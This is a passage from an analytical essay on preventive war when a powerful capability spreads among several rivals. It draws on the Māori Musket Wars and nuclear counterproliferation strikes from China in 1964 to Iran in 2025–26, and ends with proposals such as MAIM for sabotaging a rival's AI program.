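where δ is again the weight of the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.9, w at 0.5 and w′ at 0.3, the threshold is about 0.28. If s is only 0.1, the allies can keep the peace by giving the opponent 68 percent of the stake in each period until the alliance is complete, after which it receives 30 percent. Above the threshold, the opponent attacks as soon as an attempt to complete the alliance fails. The probability of war is then 1 − s, so it jumps from zero to about 72 percent at the threshold and falls back to 10 percent when s is 0.9.

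States that ally against a rival are safest if they do so slowly, or so fast that the rival has no time to react. France and Russia took nearly three years to negotiate their alliance of 1894 and kept it secret from Germany. Benson and Smith find little evidence that states went to war between 1817 and 2007 to stop an alliance from forming. They think this is because allies usually make their plans less threatening.

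The main example is German reunification in 1990. The Soviet Union had about 400,000 troops in East Germany and opposed a united Germany joining NATO. It accepted after West Germany agreed to limit its army and lend the Soviet Union large sums, and after the Western powers allowed Soviet troops to leave gradually. Georgia is the opposite case. NATO promised it eventual membership in April 2008, and Russia invaded in August. This example is less convincing because much of the evidence is statements by Russian leaders, who had an interest in blaming NATO.

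A coalition that forms quickly against an AI rival may bring on the war it was meant to make unnecessary, but if it forms slowly enough to avoid provoking an attack, the rival may catch up before it is ready. Preparing in secret is difficult for a coalition that needs help from private companies in several countries.

The model also assumes one opponent that can accept concessions and keep a bargain. A government can do this, and a large company perhaps can. If the capability is in an open repository, nobody can make promises on behalf of everyone with a copy. An alliance that made a deal with one state would still face everyone else who has the capability, and its growing military strength would do little to stop people from using a file they already have.

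### Collusion between the leading powers

If free-riding grows with the number of states, two great powers might do better acting alone than in a larger group. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) explains the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons partly as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each wanted to keep the bomb from most other countries, and each had influence over states that the other could not easily control. Even so, when Washington sounded out Moscow in 1963 and 1964 about acting against China's nuclear program, no action followed.

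The United States and China could in principle do the same for AI. Each would get a large part of the benefit and could notice if the other stopped doing its share. But such a bargain would only keep other holders of the capability from catching up. It would not change the rivalry between the two countries, which is the most likely reason for a preventive war.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, doubt that two powers are enough, because the European Union and others also have significant AI capabilities and private companies may matter as much as states. They add that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories. That claim seems too strong for compute, since the United States and China hold so much of it and few companies make the best chips. It is more persuasive for weights and methods, which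 the two governments could not take back from everyone even if they agreed to try.

### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose a somewhat larger group, a cartel of the leading AI states and companies. The members would keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, so that governments could see what their rivals were building and would have less reason to fear a hidden advance. They might require special hardware for military systems, separate networks or a digital watermark, and inspect one another to check. The cartel would not aim to stop AI or attack anyone.

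Free-riding makes joint action such as a strike difficult, because states that refuse to contribute still end up safer. A cartel avoids some of this problem because its members could supply things that outsiders want, such as military AI or security guarantees, only to states that accept its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters coordinate their sales of nuclear technology, shut India out of much of this trade until the group granted it an exemption in 2008.

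Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for similar reasons. American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if they were left out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Timber companies can charge more for wood with a recognized certificate. In the Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep war-financing diamonds off the market, governments provide customs checks that companies could not organize themselves. Governments are also major customers for AI, so they could make membership a condition of their contracts.

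This might work well for a company that sells to governments, but it offers much less to a group that downloads a free model and never intends to sell anything. Such a group has no contract to lose and no reason to watermark a weapon it builds with the model.

The cartel also depends on conditions that a government considering preventive war would probably doubt. Vaynman and Volpe say that members will be too tempted to cheat unless they cannot keep a secret lead for long or gain very much from one, and unless the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries. A state that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance would therefore have the strongest motive to strike a rival and the least reason to trust a cartel.

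Leaks make some of these conditions easier to meet, because a secret lead is worth less if others will soon copy it. Leaks also make it harder to define who belongs in the cartel. A cartel that included China could perhaps persuade the Chinese companies behind most free models to hold back the most dangerous models they develop in future. But existing copies would remain, and a developer outside the cartel could release the next model.

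## What happened when muskets spread among the Māori tribes?

Between 1818 and the 1830s, the Māori tribes of New Zealand fought a long series of wars with muskets bought from European ships. Most historians call these the Musket Wars. Traders sold to anyone who could pay, and no tribe could cut off the supply. The wars are therefore an early case of a powerful weapon reaching many rivals from outside. Bas and Coe use them to illustrate their model of war over a spreading technology.

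Māori tribes had always fought one another, usually hand to hand with clubs of wood or stone. These clashes were often ritualized and killed relatively few people, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website. The site puts the total population at the time at perhaps 100,000.

### First access in the north

European ships called most often at the Bay of Islands, in the far north. This gave the local tribe, Ngāpuhi, a near-monopoly on the firearms trade (Hepburn-Roper 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*).

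The first muskets gave the Māori tribes little advantage. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui, the Ngāti Whātua tribe ambushed a force from the neighboring Ngāpuhi tribe and beat it with traditional weapons, although the Ngāpuhi had some muskets. The guns were slow to reload and often failed to fire. The dead included two brothers of Hongi Hika, who later became Ngāpuhi's best-known war leader.

Ten years later, a few muskets could decide a battle. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) describes two Ngāpuhi expeditions that set out in 1818 to raid the Bay of Plenty and the East Cape. One had 800 men and only 35 muskets. The musketeers shot the enemy's chiefs and leading fighters, and the rest often fled or stood bewildered. A veteran of an 1819 raid on the Cook Strait region, at the other end of the North Island, recalled that his party had four guns. When defenders climbed their towers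 to throw stones, the marksmen shot them down, and the survivors thought a god was killing them.

The 1818 expeditions reputedly brought home some 2,000 prisoners. Ngāpuhi put captives to work growing food and traded it for more guns. A musket cost about ten large pigs in 1820, and from 1818 to 1824 Ngāpuhi accepted little except firearms and ammunition for their produce.

Ngāpuhi chiefs also competed with one another. By 1820 Hongi Hika had fewer guns than two rivals within the tribe, and he sailed to England partly to get more. He returned through Sydney in 1821 with about 300. Later that year he attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Tāmaki, now Auckland, with about 1,000 muskets against their 100. He fought in the Waikato in 1822 and at Rotorua in 1823, where the defenders, Te Arawa, reputedly had a single musket.

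These victories were difficult. At Tāmaki and Rotorua the defenders charged the musketeers, fought them at close quarters and forced them to retreat. Hongi recovered by using a traditional wedge formation. His men could step out of it to fire and withdraw into it when the enemy charged again.

### The other tribes arm themselves

The tribes farther south rushed to buy muskets of their own. They grew extra potatoes, raised pigs and dressed flax for the traders. The artist Augustus Earle, who visited in 1827, wrote that Māori produced these goods to exchange for firearms and not for their own comfort, in a passage quoted in Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*. Bentley collected figures on the spread of the guns, some of them from a 1970 article by D. Urlich:

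| Year | Muskets |
|---|---|
| 1820 | About 500 at the Bay of Islands |
| 1821 | Between 1,000 and 2,000 at the Bay of Islands |
| 1830 | Sydney exports 2,120 to New Zealand by mid-August; Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa each have one per warrior |
| 1831 | Sydney exports 5,888 by early December; Ngāti Hauā and Ngāiterangi are fully armed |
| 1832 | Waikato is fully armed |

Hepburn-Roper's study of shipping records found that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s, or more than one for every six people if the population was still near 100,000.

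Ngāpuhi's dominance was over by 1825, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. Hongi was shot in battle in 1827 and died the next year. Other tribes were by then fighting major wars of their own. Waikato invaded Taranaki, on the west coast, in 1826 and attacked again in the early 1830s. Keane recounts in *Musket wars* that Ngāti Toa and its allies began crossing to the South Island in 1827 and captured much of its north.

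Large battles became rare once most tribes had muskets. Defenders rebuilt their fortified villages, called pā, so that they could withstand gunfire and shoot back from inside, and attackers could no longer expect a quick victory. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that the tribes were tired of war, that their economies could not sustain fighting on this scale and that chiefs had begun to listen to Christian missionaries.

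Nobody knows how many people died. Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* puts the likely toll at around 20,000 from direct and indirect causes, about a fifth of the population. Bas and Coe cite estimates that the population fell by more than a quarter. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths, which would have been most of the Māori population if it was only about 100,000.

The historian Angela Ballara considers those early claims badly inflated. According to New Zealand Books' review of *Taua*, her 2003 history of the wars, she counts 300 to 500 dead at Kaiapoi, in the South Island, where earlier accounts had more than 1,400, and 60 at Te Tōtara, where they had 1,000. She also points out that empty land does not prove a massacre, because people often left a dangerous district and came back once tensions eased.

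### A passing advantage or older feuds?

Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes fought because they expected to lose their advantage. A tribe with muskets was far stronger than one without, but it knew European ships would soon trade at other places along the coast. It could not predict where they would land or stop the people there from buying muskets. War was also easy for the armed side, since its men could shoot from a distance and carry potatoes to feed themselves on long expeditions. In the model, the power the armed tribes expected to lose outweighed the damage and effort of fighting, so no concession by their neighbors could have prevented war.

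This fits the circumstances well, but Bas and Coe don't quote any Māori leader saying he attacked to keep a neighbor from getting guns. They infer the motive from what the armed tribes stood to lose.

Most historians of the wars begin with the quarrels between the tribes. R. D. Crosby's *The Musket Wars* (1999) combines this explanation with the spread of muskets. According to Pond, in *Martial arts*, it treats the musket as the "base cause" of the wars and utu as their "driving force". Utu is the obligation to settle a score, which Crosby understands as revenge. Pond objects that Crosby never examines this premise.

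Ballara rejects the idea that more muskets meant more fighting. She argues that Māori tribes went to war as a last resort when peacemaking failed, and that most of these wars continued disputes that would have led to fighting anyway. Tribes had sent expeditions over long distances before they had muskets, and at least two later did so with relatively few. Her account easily explains Hongi's war against Ngāti Whātua, who had killed his brothers.

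Ballara and another historian, James Belich, also argue that the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket did. Custom required men to grow the kūmara, or sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per acre. That left men free to fight for longer and farther from home.

In his New Zealand Books review, Rawiri Taonui admires Ballara's research but thinks she may underrate the musket, particularly where only one side had it. The timing supports him. Feuds and customs were much the same in 1800 as in 1820, so they explain whom a tribe fought better than why the fighting grew when it did. Potatoes can help explain the growth, but Māori still had them when the fighting declined. The largest campaigns came when a few tribes had most of the guns, and large battles became rare after the others caught up. Joel Polack, a trader who lived in New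 Zealand in the 1830s, thought Māori had less to fear from one another because their strength was now equal. War-weariness and the missionaries may account for part of the decline, and we cannot use the dates to separate their influence from that of the guns.

It is harder to show that these were preventive wars. Ngāti Pāoa would have been a sensible target for one, because it had traded with European ships since 1794 and was already acquiring muskets. But the raiders who went to Cook Strait in 1819 attacked people who were much less likely to threaten the Bay of Islands. In 1835, when most mainland tribes had guns, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama invaded the Chatham Islands and devastated the Moriori, a pacifist people. The invaders can hardly have feared that the Moriori would overtake them. The armed tribes clearly exploited their advantage while they had it. It is plausible that they hurried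 because they expected to lose it, but this has not been proven.

### Whether a victory slowed the spread

No victory cut off the supply of muskets, and several defeated tribes were well armed within ten years. Ngāpuhi defeated Waikato in 1822, but Waikato was fully armed by 1832 and, in Keane's account, successfully defended its lands against invaders from the north.

Ngāti Toa recovered even faster. In 1821 the Waikato tribes drove it and its chief, Te Rauparaha, out of Kāwhia, on the west coast. Ngāti Toa moved south, captured Kāpiti Island and made it a base. By 1830 the tribe had a musket for every warrior, about two years before Waikato did. Driving Ngāti Toa out of Kāwhia had not prevented it from becoming one of the best-armed tribes in the country.

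Defeat could well have delayed a tribe's arming, because the tribe lost people to death and slavery, and with them the labor that would have paid for guns. No one seems to have measured such delays, and there is no sign that they slowed the arming of the tribes as a whole.

The raids probably sped up the spread of muskets. Any tribe that had been raided, or had seen a neighbor raided, had an urgent reason to buy them. Sydney's musket exports to New Zealand rose from about 285 a month in 1830 to about 525 in 1831, while the average value of a musket rose from 19 to 27 shillings. Quantity and price usually rise together when demand grows, although traders were also shipping better guns. At Kāwhia in 1832, a good musket traded for nearly 800 pounds of dressed flax. The winning tribes also bought more muskets, trading food grown by their captives.

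Trade would have spread the guns in any case. Sydney's shipping grew rapidly from the late 1820s, and its merchants wanted flax, timber, pork and potatoes. The colonial authorities were unwilling to hamper such a profitable business, and even the Royal Navy took part. In 1834 HMS *Buffalo* traded 230 military muskets to Ngāpuhi for a cargo of timber. The raids explain only part of the demand for muskets, but they gave other tribes a strong reason to buy whatever guns the traders offered.

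Although defeating one rival did little to preserve an advantage, armed tribes still had reasons to fight. A successful raid also brought captives, plunder and prestige, and sometimes land, so it could be worthwhile even if every other tribe went on buying guns. In the model of several holders above, a strike gains the leader only a longer lead. A state that bombed a rival's data centers would gain nothing comparable to the spoils of a raid, so its case for war would depend much more heavily on whether the strike preserved its lead.

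### Muskets, weights and chips

Muskets spread much more slowly than a leaked AI model could, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and the second holder doesn't need to find a trader. Ships had to carry muskets across the sea, and a tribe had to work for months to earn each one. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, the owner then needed a reliable supply of gunpowder and lead and had to stay on good terms with Europeans who could provide ammunition and repairs. About 25 years passed between the first battle with muskets and the time when the major northern tribes were fully armed.

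The first tribes to buy muskets kept their advantage for years because they had many more guns than their neighbors. An AI power needs compute as well as weights, and compute is more like muskets than weights are, because a state has to buy or make chips in large numbers and keep them supplied with electricity and replacement parts. If weights were enough, a leak could end the leader's advantage almost at once, leaving little time to exploit it by war.

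The European traders who sold muskets had no stake in which tribe won, and no tribe could order them to stop selling. Ngāpuhi had a near-monopoly because ships favored its harbor, and lost it as ships traded elsewhere. The United States, by contrast, is one of the rivals in AI and can forbid companies to sell advanced chips to the other. If Ngāpuhi had held that kind of power over the merchants in Sydney, it might have kept its advantage much longer without raiding anyone.

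## What does the nuclear record show about attacking one program among several?

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than muskets did. Eighty years after the first test, only nine states have them, and each needed years of work at large plants that a rival could try to find and bomb. Governments have therefore often had to decide whether to attack one program while others continued.

### Which programs states attack

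In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have the bomb. Their statistical analysis found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and fear of international condemnation did not appear to matter either. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

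The finding about the consequences of attacking is surprising, because accounts of individual decisions often mention them. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. George W. Bush refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 partly because he expected "severe blowback". The statistical finding and these accounts can both be right, since the study counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. Fear of the consequences may stop a government from attacking without keeping it from drawing up plans.

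None of the three factors measures how many other states had the bomb or were trying to build it, so the study cannot show whether additional programs make an attack less likely. It does suggest that states choose which programs to attack mainly by whom they fear. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria but did not bomb Algeria's, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war. Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building a bomb or built one, and nobody attacked them. Every non-nuclear state whose program was attacked had an undemocratic government.

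The same two researchers also studied how well 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had worked. Peacetime raids delayed the target only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Raids worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest legal case. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary for a general audience, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) add that a raid can scare off the target's foreign suppliers. These findings cover only the target, so evidence about the other programs has to come from individual cases.

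### China, 1963–64

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and China was on its way to becoming the fifth nuclear power. The prospect alarmed President Kennedy. One of his officials later recalled him wondering aloud about sending an unmarked plane to destroy the Chinese plants: "maybe we could do it, or maybe the Soviet Union could do it".

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear program. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that an American attack could escalate, and that Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in or fought back. In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private talk about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who instead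 complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's program or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that he could not isolate China as long as France also refused to join the test ban treaty, and that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

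The other nuclear programs made it harder to act against China's. Moscow worried about Germany gaining a say over the use of nuclear weapons, and France's refusal gave Moscow a reason, or at least an excuse, not to single out China. Kennedy would consider giving up the NATO force in exchange for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

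Taiwan was keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, suggested a commando raid if the United States provided transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, one of the suspected nuclear sites, without being shot down. By December American planners also had a bombing plan, but it needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

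Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful assessment in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defenses. An attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's, but retaliation might fall on Taiwan or on American bases in Asia. Johnson did not think a Chinese bomb was dangerous enough to justify the risk, because American forces could reach China while China could not reach the United States. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other would-be nuclear states.

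On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to attack alone and unprovoked. They still wanted to approach Moscow again about acting jointly. Ten days later, Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin told National Security Adviser Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons would make no difference to either superpower. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

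A raid on China's nuclear program could easily have failed. In a July 1963 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), American intelligence analysts admitted substantial gaps in their information. They expected China to use plutonium and suspected it would come from a reactor at Baotou. China's first bomb used enriched uranium instead, which the plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964. Robert Johnson had thought that plant was unfinished and might be impossible to finish.

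After China's nuclear test, intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of Japan and India were considering their own programs. India tested a device in 1974, while Japan never built one. An attack on China might have delayed India's decision, as Robert Johnson expected, but India had also fought Pakistan and had other reasons to want a bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) describes a 1961 Air Force proposal to respond to a Chinese bomb by spreading nuclear weapons to allies and possibly to India. After the test, a presidential committee considered combining attacks on China's plants with a blockade of France's test sites in the Pacific, but it rejected the idea and recommended a treaty.

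Nobody went to war over China's program, and the aggression that Kennedy feared did not follow. An American strike would have benefited Taiwan, India and possibly Japan, while the United States and Taiwan would have faced most of the danger. Khrushchev was reluctant to act against another communist state, and nothing suggests that he hoped the Americans would do the job for him, so the Soviet refusal was probably not free-riding. According to the historians Shen and Xia, Soviet aid had laid the foundation of China's program before Moscow withdrew its last specialists in 1960. Moscow did consider striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border, but by then China had the bomb.

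### Other requests for help

Washington was not the only government to look for a partner. Fuhrmann's survey includes several later attempts:

| Date | State seeking help | State it approached | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Soviet Union | United States | South Africa | Washington did not agree, and nobody struck |
| 1977 | Israel | Iran | Iraq | Iran declined, but bombed the reactor itself in 1980, after Iraq had invaded |
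| After June 1981 | Libya | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel | Neither showed much interest, and Libya did not strike |
| 1982–87 | India | Israel | Pakistan | India planned a raid but called it off |
| 2007 | Israel | United States | Syria | Bush declined, and Israel struck alone |

None of these requests led to a joint attack. Israel eventually attacked both Iraq and Syria alone, which fits the expectation that the state with the most at stake acts. The list is limited evidence of free-riding, because the states that declined often feared the target less or had no quarrel with it. It would also omit any requests that succeeded in secret or that nobody wrote down.

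### Iraq, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel lost nobody, and Iraq did not retaliate. Many American and Israeli officials came to regard the raid as a model of what a small attack can do. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

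Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Even an advanced design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much Osirak could have made in a year varied widely:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
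| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

These times assume that nobody noticed. Reiter thinks somebody would have, since making enough material for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel. Roger Richter, a former international inspector, was less confident and pointed out that Iraq could invent reasons to keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout those months, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

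The raid may also have made Saddam Hussein try harder to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter reports that Hussein had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. The two accounts disagree about how much of a weapons effort the raid interrupted, but both report that Iraq worked harder after it.

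Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council's staff, makes a good case for the raid. He argues that the delay only had to last until the Gulf War of 1991, after which sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from finishing. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the attack. But France might have restricted supplies anyway, because François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president the month before. And Israel could not have known in 1981 that Hussein would invade Kuwait and provoke a much larger war against Iraq. Without that war, the raid would probably have delayed Iraq's program by about a decade and left Iraq more determined at the end of it.

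By 1981 seven states besides Israel had tested a nuclear device or were widely believed to have built one. In the model of several holders above, removing one competitor from such a large field gains almost nothing. Israel could still gain a good deal, because most of those seven states did not threaten it and it had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East. It faced roughly one rival that was about to end that advantage. The raid therefore resembles a war fought to keep a monopoly, the kind that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely over AGI, although Israel's monopoly was only regional.

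Israel took the military risk and much of the blame. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, gained a great deal. It had turned down a joint strike in 1977, and its own attack in 1980 did only minor damage. The United States also gained a great deal, and Dick Cheney, its defense secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the Gulf War easier. Saudi Arabia, however, agreed to help pay for a new Iraqi reactor, which France never built.

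The raid did not visibly slow other countries' nuclear programs. Pakistan kept enriching uranium, and from 1982 India considered a similar raid on Pakistan. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times from 1984, during a war that gave Iran its own reasons to want a bomb.

### One supplier and several buyers

A. Q. Khan was based at the Pakistani plant that India decided not to bomb. He had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and taken home designs for European centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan's program therefore owed a lot to something much like a leak of methods. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They also offered help to Iraq in 1990, but the Gulf War began before anything came of it.

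In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly over a nuclear program that no longer existed. Khan's network had approached four countries, and Iraq was the only one that had bought nothing from it.

The three customers then made different decisions about their nuclear programs. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its program and let inspectors verify it. Iran continued to develop uranium enrichment, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had stopped designing a weapon in late 2003. North Korea had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months before the invasion and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

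Supporters of the Iraq war often credit it with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program, and fear of invasion may have hurried a bargain that Libya already wanted. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion began. But Libya had wanted to escape sanctions for years. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, lists it among several states that had offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with Washington. The seizure in October 2003 of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya also showed how much Western governments already knew. The effects of these three pressures are hard to separate because all were at work in the same year.

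North Korea publicly drew the opposite lesson from the same war, saying that Iraq's fate showed the need for a powerful deterrent. It was in a much better position than Libya to build one, because it had its own reactor and a stock of plutonium, while Libya's centrifuges were mostly unassembled. It could also shell Seoul. Fuhrmann reports that the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994, and that South Korea had thought about it as early as 1991. Washington held back partly because it expected the war to be too damaging, and a diplomatic agreement ended that crisis for some years. The 2006 bomb used plutonium from North Korea's own reactor, so closing down Khan's centrifuge network earlier would not have prevented it.

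Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to rebuild after an attack, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed up its program. Her argument is about states that have been bombed, but it seems to fit states that watch an attack on another fairly well too, because a threat that persuades a state far from a bomb to make a deal may persuade a state close to one to finish. If several rivals hold the leaked AI capability, the weakest may therefore give up after a strike while the strongest becomes more dangerous.

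When the invasion of Iraq began, eight states already had nuclear weapons, and Khan had supplied three others. The United States and its partners suffered losses in the war, including about 4,500 American service members killed, and Iraqis suffered far more, with well over 100,000 civilian deaths. Iran, one of Khan's customers, gained in one important respect because the war removed its main regional enemy.

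Khan's network collapsed for other reasons. Intelligence agencies had penetrated it, the seizure of the ship exposed it, and Pakistan made Khan stop under American pressure. He confessed on television in February 2004. Investigators later found electronic drawings for a nuclear weapon on computers belonging to his Swiss associates, and nobody could establish how many other copies existed. North Korea had become a supplier as well as a buyer, and it helped Syria build a reactor. Israel destroyed that reactor in 2007, but the raid left North Korea's own program intact.

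### Iran, 2025–26

By June 2025 nine states had nuclear weapons, and two of them, Israel and Pakistan, were close enough to Iran to matter to its neighbors. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, and American bombers joined on June 22, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* calls the American contribution vital. Potential partners had turned Israel down for decades, but now it had the help of the United States, which could reach the most deeply buried targets.

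In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, mainly because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. That forecast was wrong, but events fit their theory better than their forecast. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, and one Israeli strike that April destroyed a radar that helped protect the nuclear facilities at Isfahan and Natanz, according to the Washington Institute. When Israel attacked in 2025, the two countries therefore had the history of violence that the statistical study associates with such attacks.

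Their doubts about what bombing could achieve have held up well. They warned that Iran's program was spread over many sites, that some might be secret, and that Iran had enough experts of its own to rebuild. The Washington Institute likewise counted more than half a dozen important sites, some hardened and buried, and expected some capability to survive.

Some of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear material, estimated that before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025, inspectors still could not verify where it was or what condition it was in. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, but many others who knew how to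 build and run centrifuges remained. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the program at a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed up to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign.

Iraq and Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed them. Iran did, on a large scale, although the BESA Center judges that its retaliation in 2025 had little effect. Iran also hit targets in countries that had not attacked it, firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar in June 2025 and attacking the Gulf data centers in March 2026. Some Gulf governments had wanted Iran's program stopped, and Fuhrmann mentions that King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia once supported an attack. Leaving the bombing to Israel and the United States did not ensure that these governments would avoid retaliation.

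The strikes on Iran do not seem to have ended interest in nuclear protection elsewhere in the region. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan, which some observers read as a claim on Pakistan's nuclear umbrella. Israel had bombed Qatar's capital eight days earlier, so Iran was probably not the Saudis' only concern. Saudi Arabia has also pursued a civilian nuclear deal with the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reviewed that deal's concessions and safeguards in November 2026. Both projects began before the attack on Iran and neither is a weapons program, but Saudi Arabia has evidently not dropped them now that Iran is weaker.

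### Uranium and copied files

Attackers in these cases could concentrate on a few plants because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are scarce. Khan's customers could copy a centrifuge drawing in minutes, but they needed years to build and run the machines. Libya had even obtained drawings for a weapon, but they were of little use without highly enriched uranium.

Model weights are closer to a finished product than to uranium, and the nearest equivalent to uranium is compute. The few suppliers of compute can refuse to replace what a strike destroys, as France did after the strike on Osirak. But thousands of companies have ordinary commercial reasons to buy AI chips, whereas 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent has little use outside a weapons program.

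A bomb also needs a minimum amount of plutonium, which better methods can reduce only to a physical limit. An attacker that destroys most of the target's plutonium can expect the remainder to be too little for a bomb until the target makes more. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so the chips that survive a strike may later be enough to reach it.

Nuclear material is also much easier to track than copies of a file, which weigh nothing and leave no debris when someone runs them. After China's test in 1964, American aircraft collected debris from the cloud, and within days scientists could tell that the bomb had used uranium. IAEA inspectors can weigh and sample a country's stock, but they need access. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and the attacking governments knew less about Iran's most dangerous material than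 before.

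## Do current proposals to strike an AI rival hold up when others have the capability?

Most current writing on stopping a rival's AI program by force concerns two states, the United States and China. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of interactions between them. After a leak, a strike on one rival stops the shift in power only if the others who have the capability cannot soon do what that rival was about to do.

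### Sabotage and nonproliferation

MAIM, short for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, comes from a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, so a state that expects this has little reason to try. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to bombing a data center. The three consider such sabotage relatively easy and think the AI superpowers already face this threat.

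They are concerned about losing control of AI as well as about the balance of power. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival.

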